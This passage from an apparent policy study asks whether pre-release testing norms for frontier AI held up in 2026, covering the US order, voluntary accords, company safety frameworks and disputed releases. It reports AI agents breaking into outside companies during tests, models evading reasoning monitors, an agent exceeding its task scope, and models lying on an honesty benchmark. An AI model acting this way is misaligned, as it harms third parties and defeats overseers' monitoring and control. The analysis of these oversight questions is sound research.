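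Cairncross, one of the two reported managers, then left. In November the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would succeed him, according to Al-Ahed News' *Pentagon Official Kirsten Davies Named New US National Cyber Director*. Al-Ahed is a partisan Lebanese outlet that was relaying news agencies and Axios, so its account of the reasons for the change deserves little weight. The departure matters because the June order also requires the NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director before designating a covered model. By the end of November, both the centre and this part of the review were waiting for new people or had just got them.

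Much of this resembles what Peters and Hogwood described. The organisation has changed its name twice since 2023 and still exists, but its work has changed more than its survival suggests.

### Whether British testers could see the models first

UK AISI depends on American companies for most of the models it is best known for testing, and it cannot require them to share those models. In September the Trump administration reportedly asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release, apparently so that American testers would see them first. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report on 11 October, says the administration has since dropped the request. Reuters got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the evidence for the reversal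 comes from a single newspaper.

If the reports are accurate, UK AISI nearly lost its early access to models without any change in British law, American law or its own budget. CAISI had stopped publishing, so UK AISI was the main official source of public measurements of frontier models. A request from Washington could have delayed those measurements until after a model was on sale.

The administration wanted to control who tested models and when, but it didn't argue that nobody should test them. In Deitelhoff's terms, this was a dispute over how the testing norm applies, which is less dangerous to the norm than a dispute over whether it should exist.

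### The accord and the new task force

By late September, concern had shifted from how models could help attackers to what AI agents had done on their own, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems behave as intended, and to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

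The accord is voluntary, and Trump described what he wanted as "tremendous self-policing". His administration has not explained how it will check that the companies comply. The wording also leaves out the danger that Mythos revealed. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software on request is working as intended, so an auditor could approve it under the accord without measuring how capable it is of cyberattacks. The reported terms also do not tie audits to release dates. The accord may well be useful, but as a rule about testing before release it adds little to the June order.

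On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, where CAISSI is. Five days later the force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This sounds firmer than anything in the order or the accord, but developers report incidents only after harm or a near miss. The reports could still help testing by showing which dangers the tests had missed.

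### Attention had not moved on

All these changes took place while people were still paying attention. In the midterm elections on 3 November, the Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Because the question combined AI with data centres, some of these voters may have been angry about electricity bills and had no opinion on testing models. Even so, the public had hardly reached the boredom of Downs's later stages.

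Congress was also becoming more active. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting her FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, and she might proceed without her Republican co-author. A group of business leaders called for the government to have authority to halt catastrophically risky models. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream had shifted again, and a window that the June order might have closed seemed to be reopening. However, Trump can still veto what the new Congress passes. Several states, the European Union and Australia have pursued their own laws.

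Public concern was high when the administration shortened the review, halted the public reports and kept the framework private. That makes 2026 quite a good test of whether attention keeps a rule strong, though a poor one of what happens when attention fades. Concern did bring new measures, such as the accord and the duty to report incidents, but it did little to protect the details of the old ones, which very few voters would have known about.

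### How the arrangement scores

Whether the rule still stands is usually the easiest of the four measures to judge, and the arrangement appears to do well on it. By the beginning of December, Trump had not withdrawn the June order, and the framework and the accord also remained. However, the order rests on a president's signature, as Biden's did, and the companies can leave the accord. The framework is secret, so the public can confirm that it exists but would not necessarily know if officials rewrote or narrowed it.

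Coverage is mostly unknown. OpenAI's statement about Astra accounts for one model, and other developers may have submitted theirs without saying so. Outsiders can't calculate the share of releases covered, because the number of models that qualify is also secret. They could at least count how many of Tarnwick's twelve releases went to testers. The order doesn't cover risks other than cyberattacks.

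The public knows little about the depth of the reviews beyond their maximum length, since the actual length of each is unknown. The NSA staff who run the benchmark may well be better at judging cyber abilities than any other evaluators, and classified tests may be harder to train for. These advantages have to be weighed against the loss of published reports, which had let other specialists find errors and compare models.

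The American government stopped releases for about two weeks in 2026, so its power over them was more than nominal. But it acted outside the process it had just ordered and did not explain its reasons in public. No review under the framework is publicly known to have delayed or changed a release, though changes may have been made privately.

The arrangement is strong on paper but covers areas outside cyber poorly, and the rest cannot be judged with any confidence. This is worse than it sounds because the norm depends on other people noticing when someone breaks it.

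### Weakened, or moved into the security agencies?

The government arguably weakened testing almost as soon as it adopted it. Officials had talked about requiring a licence, but the measure Trump signed only invited developers to take part. The only civilian centre for testing models lost two directors and stopped publishing. AP reports that Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that letting developers police themselves without clarifying the government's role weakens independent checks. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, wonders what government testing is for if companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. AP notes that developers can end those evaluators' access whenever they choose.

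The other reading is that testing moved to the security agencies and the White House. The NSA got the benchmark, the intelligence director got the task force, a Pentagon official joined its leadership, and the White House drew CAISSI's senior staff closer. If so, public reports would be scarce because intelligence agencies had taken over work that scientists used to do, and the shortage would be little guide to how much testing goes on. Some people who follow CAISSI think its staff could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being nearer to Trump.

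Moving the work has drawbacks even if none of it is lost. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think the security agencies have expertise in their own fields but lean towards secrecy and central control, adapt poorly to commercial technology, and have little experience of regulating domestic companies. They expect that such agencies could easily persuade politicians to ban an alarming open-weight model. Toh adds that treating model safety as a national security matter makes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights lower priorities. Leicht and Phillips-Robins would have started with CAISI for voluntary reviews of cyber risks, partly because it had the best chance of keeping the developers' cooperation.

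Testing for cyberattack risks probably did move. The order gave the decision to an agency that has far more people and money than CAISSI and already does closely related work. At least one major developer says it took part. No security agency received a comparable task for biological weapons or loss of control, so CAISSI's weakness is a real loss for those risks. Some of its staff may still be doing careful work on them, but they have no permanent director and publish nothing.

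The security agencies might keep testing for a long time, since they have secure budgets and seldom disappear. Their testers could develop habits and standards that survive several presidents. But secret testing wouldn't spread a norm, because outsiders can't criticise a developer for skipping a test if they never learn which models should have had one. Secrecy would also hide a decline in testing. If reviews shrank from 30 days to four, the people best placed to know would be a few NSA staff and the developer, and the developer would have little reason to complain.

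The government could settle the question without revealing the benchmark by publishing how many models it reviewed each year, how many days it had with them on average, and how often a developer changed something afterwards. Developers could publish the same figures for their own models in their system cards. From January, the new committee chairs in Congress can also ask for these figures, in a closed session if necessary.

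## Have AI developers kept testing models before release?

The American testing arrangements of 2026 are voluntary, so whether testing continues is mostly up to the developers. They had been making promises about testing for almost three years before Mythos. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT appeared, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

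The first of the eight commitments was to have people inside and outside the company "red-team" new models, or deliberately attack them to find out what harm they could do. Others covered public reports and the protection of a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The Biden-Harris Administration's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, called the commitments a critical step towards responsible AI. According to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), a same-day AP story, the companies accepted some outside oversight without saying who would do it or who would hold them to account.

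The first seven companies also limited their commitments to models more powerful overall than any then available, so the commitments did not cover a model that only matched rival models. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

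These scores measure what companies documented, not what they did. Companies may have done more than they documented, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and security teams have good reasons to keep quiet. The scores may also overstate some companies' testing, since a company that described two days of red-teaming could earn the same point as one that described two months. Nobody was assigned to monitor the companies, and Wang and colleagues add that the public record does not show whether anyone behaved differently because of the commitments. Unlike Biden's executive order, the commitments survived the change of president in January 2025.

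### Shorter tests and late reports

Complaints about the tests grew in 2025. The Financial Times reported in April that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, when testers had previously had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of that model's dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

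The company described its testing more favorably in its questionnaire answers, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). It named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers, and said that assessors of o3, a model released in April 2025, had received early versions as well as the final candidates. Both accounts can be true, since the company could have used many testers and given each very little time.

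Developers also published some reports late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July without a model card.

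The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade AI developers. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), one expert wrote that minimal investment in outside evaluation had lowered their confidence. By December, reviewers in its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) were describing a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and what the companies did. Chinese developers did better than Western ones on some indicators because Chinese rules require them to label AI content and report incidents.

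### What the frameworks promise

Whether a developer has broken its promise depends on how it worded the promise in its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, examined the wording of the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider".

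Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. According to the detailed results, a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%. The abstract gives 51%, apparently because that figure uses the best single company's score for one of the four parts.

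A median of 18% sounds worse than it is, because the benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to develop their rules. The scores also rate companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that writes little would score badly. There is reason for some caution about the 24% score of G42, an Emirati company that came third, because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework.

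The 54% is more informative because it shows that companies could promise much more without inventing new provisions. But 16 of the 65 best provisions came from companies outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, for example, promised annual outside audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but only to check whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the model was safe.

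Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, and both loosened parts of them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but in the August version it says only that it "may" give vetted outsiders less heavily edited versions of what it publishes. xAI also removed the draft's specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released between the two versions, had exceeded those thresholds in tests of its cyber abilities.

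Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that could double the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with a model that accelerates research substantially "from historical rates", which is much harder for an outsider to check. Neither company explained its changes. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company can improve its practice while simplifying its documents, but unless it gives reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it revised a document because it had learned something or because it was weakening its commitments.

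### If rivals do not keep pace

Some frameworks let developers relax safeguards when competitors are less careful. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research organisation GovAI, found explicit or implicit versions of this idea at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to lower its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025, promising to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival. Meta included the comparison with other developers in its definition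 of danger, since a model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a disaster.

The argument for relaxing safeguards when a rival's are weaker is that one company's strict safeguards achieve little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. A developer relying on this argument has to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues think each of these is hard to establish. Developers struggle to measure their own models, and they often can't see what protections a competitor uses. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people using a poorly protected model. Somebody could also combine two models with different strengths to do more damage than either would allow alone. GovAI compares this with aviation, where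 it is hard to imagine a company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

These clauses concern safeguards, so a developer could test a model thoroughly and still invoke one. They weaken the link between a test result and what happens next. If several companies measure themselves against each other, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

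### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had made the firmest promise of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if a model crossed a threshold and the required safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It began using a first version of Mythos Preview internally the same day, though the dates alone do not show a connection.

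Gallagher gives two of Anthropic's reasons in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, which monitors developers' promises. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said that staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that a model lacked a dangerous ability when finding it would force the company to stop while its rivals carried on. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

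His argument is a serious one, because many test results are ambiguous and the company judges its own models. If a positive result no longer triggers a pause, testers may be more willing to report one, though managers can also ignore it more easily. Barkett and colleagues proposed a test for telling learning from drift. By that test, Kaplan's reason looks like drift because it concerns competition, and Karnofsky's looks more like learning. Anthropic did at least publish its reasoning at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done.

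Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors who pay for expensive training runs won't accept limits on their returns. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted about two and a half years. Yet six weeks after dropping it, the company kept Mythos Preview off the market, though no rule required it to. A company can evidently hold back a model without having promised to pause, at least while its leaders want to.

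Gallagher is more worried by how Anthropic complied with SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document. In Gallagher's account, the detailed policy therefore stayed voluntary, and the document the state could enforce contained no binding safeguards. Stelling and colleagues also found the voluntary policy more comprehensive.

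### Disputes over particular releases

Two arguments in early 2026 were about what companies had to do before a particular release. One was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February and the first it classified as "High" in cybersecurity. Critics read OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, as requiring protections against misbehavior by the model itself at that level. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that the measures it had taken might not appear to meet the standard.

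OpenAI answered that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant these protections for models that could also work on their own over long periods. It also says it has no robust way to measure that ability. On this reading, the protections apply only to models that pass a test the company can't yet run reliably. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the original wording was clear. No independent body could settle the question before the model went on sale.

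The dispute over Google concerned Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. According to *AI Roundup 147*, a newsletter from December 2025, Google had delayed the first version for safety evaluations. On 12 February it released an update that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to evaluate a model again after "a material increase in performance".

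A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the Deep Think update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations still applied. When pressed, the company said additional safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on that newer model. This is plausible but unproven, and Google may well have tested the update properly. If it did, it lost much of the benefit of testing by not publishing the results before people started using the model.

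xAI tested a model, got a bad result and released it anyway. In August 2025 it set a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company explained that the model was for coding, so the limit didn't apply. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That could mean that xAI had made its models more honest, or that it had trained until the number was just low enough.

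| Model | Developer and date | Testing or rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | xAI, August 2025 | Failed the company's own limit on lying | Released |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Google, December 2025 | Safety evaluations | Delayed, then released |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | DeepSeek, December 2025 | No published safety framework | Released |
| Mistral Large 3 (open-weight) | Mistral, December 2025 | Framework promised at Seoul but not published | Released |
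| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI, February 2026 | "High" in cybersecurity | Released, with disputed safeguards |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | Google, February 2026 | Extra evaluations, unpublished | Released |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, April 2026 | Own tests and outside groups, including government bodies | Partners only |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, June 2026 | High-risk abilities in biology and cybersecurity | General version with extra safeguards, other version for partners only |
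| Muse | Meta, incident disclosed August 2026 | Cyber tests by an outside company, Irregular | Broke into another company during testing |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | SecureBio for four business days, and a US government review | Released, with its strongest cyber abilities restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, planned for October 2026 | Own tests of whether it kept to its task | Shelved |

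The only effect of testing that the table records before April 2026 is the delay to Deep Think. From April onwards, most of the models were restricted or delayed. The table probably exaggerates this change, because reporters and watchdogs pick out unusual cases and rarely cover routine updates. Four of the five models from April onwards come from Anthropic and OpenAI. They can show that testing sometimes affects releases at those two companies, but not what share of all releases is tested.

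Mistral, an open-weight developer, was one of six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their study. The Chinese open-weight developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed. They may still test their models, but outsiders have no promise to hold them to.

### Do test results now change decisions?

The two OpenAI cases at the bottom of the table are the best recent evidence that developers have kept testing models before release. At the start of September, the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic had restricted Mythos in a similar way, but OpenAI also released a more limited version of its model to ordinary customers.

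A restriction like this is less of a burden on a developer than a delay, and it does not reduce other risks. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They did so largely when testers had instructed them to, and overall Astra was less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI said it was still investigating. It deserves credit for publishing the finding, but the finding did not stop the release.

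OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra went further than Anthropic's on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back because of what people might do with its abilities. OpenAI halted Astra's rollout on 28 September because of concerns raised by its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. Tests of behaviour are less mature than tests of ability, so it is notable that OpenAI held back its next product because of the model's own behaviour.

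Still, no law or outside evaluator is known to have required this decision, and outsiders can't see how bad the test results were or what would have to improve before a release. OpenAI may have been unusually cautious in September because its earlier agents had just embarrassed it. A similar result that stopped a release in a quiet year would be much better evidence of a lasting norm.

Anthropic went furthest in November, though it did not cite a test result. In a November 30 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It had also moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he described the six-week training delay as a proactive step, not a response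 to a safety problem. The company used the time to move technical staff to safety work and build computing systems to better protect model weights.

Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so caution might have cost it money. Its shares rose by more than 10% on the day the essay was published, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. They were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise shows only that the delay did not immediately drive the price down, not that investors liked it. Amodei said that six weeks was substantial in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

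### The break-ins and the outside investigators

In July, between Mythos and these decisions, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity exercise broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers then found similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" in Irregular's tests for letting its model reach the internet. In September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

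Because these incidents happened during safety testing, they strengthened the case for evaluators to monitor training and internal use too.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigate the Hugging Face incident. They initially had two days on site and returned twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

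On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further than inviting occasional visitors. Anthropic had promised to take in outside evaluators with the kind of access that employees have, and he pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to find out whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
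- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. A second assessment, of the company's monitoring systems, still needs an agreed scope.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the tests of behaviour that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI watch training runs and correct unwanted behaviour.

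OpenAI had used outside testers for years. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published five months before Mythos, had already argued that third-party assessments help catch blind spots. The access OpenAI offered changed in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible, which is more than outside testers usually get.

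The arrangement still falls short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI controls whom they may talk to. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. He calls the agreements good work with credible partners but a retreat from what Altman had promised. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said much the same. They have a grievance, but they had also worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, had seen outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, criticises the evaluators' independence more harshly.

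The terms of publication matter most to anyone outside the company. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) points out that other experts may then be unable to check how Apollo reached those conclusions. That is a weakness, although readers can at least learn that OpenAI refused to confirm a claim.

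The public will learn less from the other evaluators. Transluce may not share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour in October, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller. All four projects are pilots, so OpenAI can end the arrangement by not starting another round.

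### Mythos or the later incidents?

Mythos probably had the most influence on the restrictions on Astra, which concern the danger that Mythos revealed and resemble Anthropic's response to it. But OpenAI had written the threshold that Astra crossed before anyone had heard of Mythos, so the restrictions also came partly from an older promise in OpenAI's own framework.

The incidents explain the later steps better. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because an agent had exceeded its instructions, and the November agreements are mostly about misbehaviour during training and internal use. Alarm about criminals using AI to find software flaws is unlikely to have led to a study of whether models secretly resist their developers. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because the agents that broke into other companies used the same kind of skill that had made Mythos famous.

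Outside pressure also played a part. OpenAI says the new assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, which it signed after the incidents. ITPro treats this as an admission that politics forced the company to act, but in the sentence it quotes, OpenAI says only that the efforts "also support" the commitments. California sued OpenAI the same week as the announcement, alleging 80 incidents of lost control, including the Hugging Face incident. Altman's pledge was also a response to Anthropic's example. Competition had therefore led OpenAI to make a promise by September, though Kaplan had given it in February as the reason for abandoning one.

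All of these steps came within a few months of a new alarm. The next useful evidence may come from Transluce, which hopes to return to OpenAI for about eight weeks in early 2027, at least six months after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI and Transluce intend the visit to cover how OpenAI uses test results in deciding whether to release a model.

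## Does the speed of AI releases make such norms fade faster?

If Transluce returns to OpenAI in early 2027 as planned, it will probably find newer models than the ones it examined in late 2026. An AI company has to choose between a thorough test and an early launch several times a year, while a Florida builder may work for years without seeing a severe hurricane.

### How quickly the lead changes

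Epoch AI tracks which model scores highest on its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one measure of general ability. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 lead changes by June 2026. The median leader since GPT-4 has lasted about seven weeks, and the longest-lasting, OpenAI's o1, stayed first for 98 days.

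The lead changed 17 times in 28 months, or about seven times a year. That may overstate the pace, because Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of lead. GPT-5, for example, lost first place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, from the same company, which scored half a point higher, although the uncertainty in each score is several points wide. Epoch AI acknowledges that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant gains. But the index covers 168 models released since the start of 2023, about four a month, and a developer could skip pre-release testing for any of them.

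The June order allows the government up to 30 days with a new model, which is about 61% of a seven-week lead. It would have been 9% of GPT-4's longer lead. A developer doesn't have to lose that time if testers start early. But if testing begins only when the model is ready to sell, the wait could use up more than half of the lead the company can expect.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, whose parameters developers keep private, by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap averaged 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A company that tests a closed model and restricts it therefore gains roughly four months, on average, before somebody may publish a model of similar general ability for anyone to download. The lag in a particular skill, such as hacking, could be longer or shorter. Test results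 from closed models also give governments some idea of what open-weight models may be able to do later in the year.

### Seven tests a year

The number of releases could matter because the risk of a breach accumulates. Suppose each change of lead gives a developer one occasion to release a model without the promised evaluation, and the chance of a breach is 10% each time. The chance of getting through seven such occasions without a breach is 0.9^7, or about 48%. A rule tested once a year at the same risk has a 90% chance of lasting the year unbroken.

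These risks are assumptions, because nobody has measured how often developers break such promises under pressure. The risk may also change from one release to the next. If each success halves the next risk, because people get better at testing and come to expect it, the risks run 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the chance of a year without a broken promise is about 81%. Normalization of deviance would raise the risk instead. If each uneventful release made managers more willing to skip the tests next time, and the risk rose by a quarter each time, the chance would be only 17%.

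| Assumed risk of a breach | Tests a year | Chance of no breach in one year | Chance of no breach in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 1 | 90% | 81% |
| Always 10% | 7 | 48% | 23% |
| Starts at 10%, halves after each success | 7 | 81% | 81% |
| Starts at 10%, rises by a quarter after each success | 7 | 17% | 0% |

A norm that gets stronger with use and is tested seven times a year is as likely to survive two years as a norm that has a constant risk of failing and is tested once a year. In the third year it becomes the more likely of the two to survive, because its risk has almost vanished. If the norm tested once a year also got stronger with each success, it would stay slightly ahead, but both would settle at about an 81% chance of survival. Frequent releases therefore mostly bring the danger forward, and multiply it only if people learn nothing from each success.

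If the risk halves with each release, more than half of the total comes with the first release and most of the rest with the next two. Public attention would then be most useful in the first few months after a shock, when it is usually strongest, and the norm could survive without it later.

The calculation is too strict in treating a breach as the end of the norm. Panke and Petersohn thought that a norm was in danger when nobody with the power to respond to a violation did so. A developer that apologised and tested late might even reinforce the norm. The calculation also treats the industry as one actor, but each company faces its own temptations, and one company's breach could make the next company's more likely.

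### Competition, stale tests and routine

Competition is the main reason to expect the risk of testing norms fading to stay high or rise. When a rival may take the lead within weeks, a month of testing puts a developer at a greater disadvantage than it did in GPT-4's time. Jared Kaplan gave competitors' speed as a reason for dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause, and several developers' frameworks allow weaker safeguards if a rival has already released a comparable model without them. More releases mean more chances for one company to do this and give the others an excuse to weaken their safeguards.

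Fast releases also make tests outdated. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the group added nine benchmarks to those it tracks in a single month, including some on cybersecurity, and then added another 13. Epoch AI can often adopt other people's benchmarks, but testers of dangerous abilities have to write many of their own and keep some of them secret, so they probably fall behind more easily. A developer that keeps running an old test because it is quick and familiar can honestly report that it tested the model, but the result is less informative each time.

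New tests can also take longer. In July 2026 Epoch AI described MirrorCode, a benchmark it built with METR, in which a model spends weeks rebuilding a real program from scratch. Nobody could run a test like that in the four business days that SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra, and even a seven-week lead might be tight. Testers need more time as models become able to work on their own for longer, but competition shortens the time they get.

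The opposite argument is that frequent releases make testing routine. A company that releases a model every few weeks needs permanent testers, software that runs the standard evaluations, and time for testing in its schedule. If it released one every five years, it would have to hire and train people each time, and a new manager might question whether testing was needed. Regular use helped drug testing last, but it did little for flood insurance, which homeowners can drop every year.

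Leading developers have permanent testers and now publish system cards for most of their important models, so the routine argument is probably right that some testing will continue. But people can get used to short tests as easily as long ones, and short tests are more convenient when releases are fast.

### Did new shocks keep attention alive in 2026?

Fast releases could also help a norm by producing new shocks before people have forgotten the last one. Attention can fade quickly, even while a crisis continues. Butler's *Americans most concerned about inflation and cost of living* reports that the share of Americans who called the war with Iran their top concern fell from 24% in April 2026 to 10% in July, although the war continued and people had become less positive about it. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) cites Gallup polls in which 46% named terrorism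 as the top problem in October 2001 and less than 1% did in August 2026. The chemical security standards that followed the 2001 attacks had expired three years before the 2026 poll.

In 2026, alarms about AI were seldom more than two months apart. The Mythos announcement came in April, the executive order and the bans in June, the Hugging Face break-in in July, and further disclosures, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the White House Accord by the end of September. However, nobody seems to have published a count of the year's news stories about AI testing, so these dates show that there was something to report but not how much coverage it got.

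Polls show widespread unease about AI in general. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view in October. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

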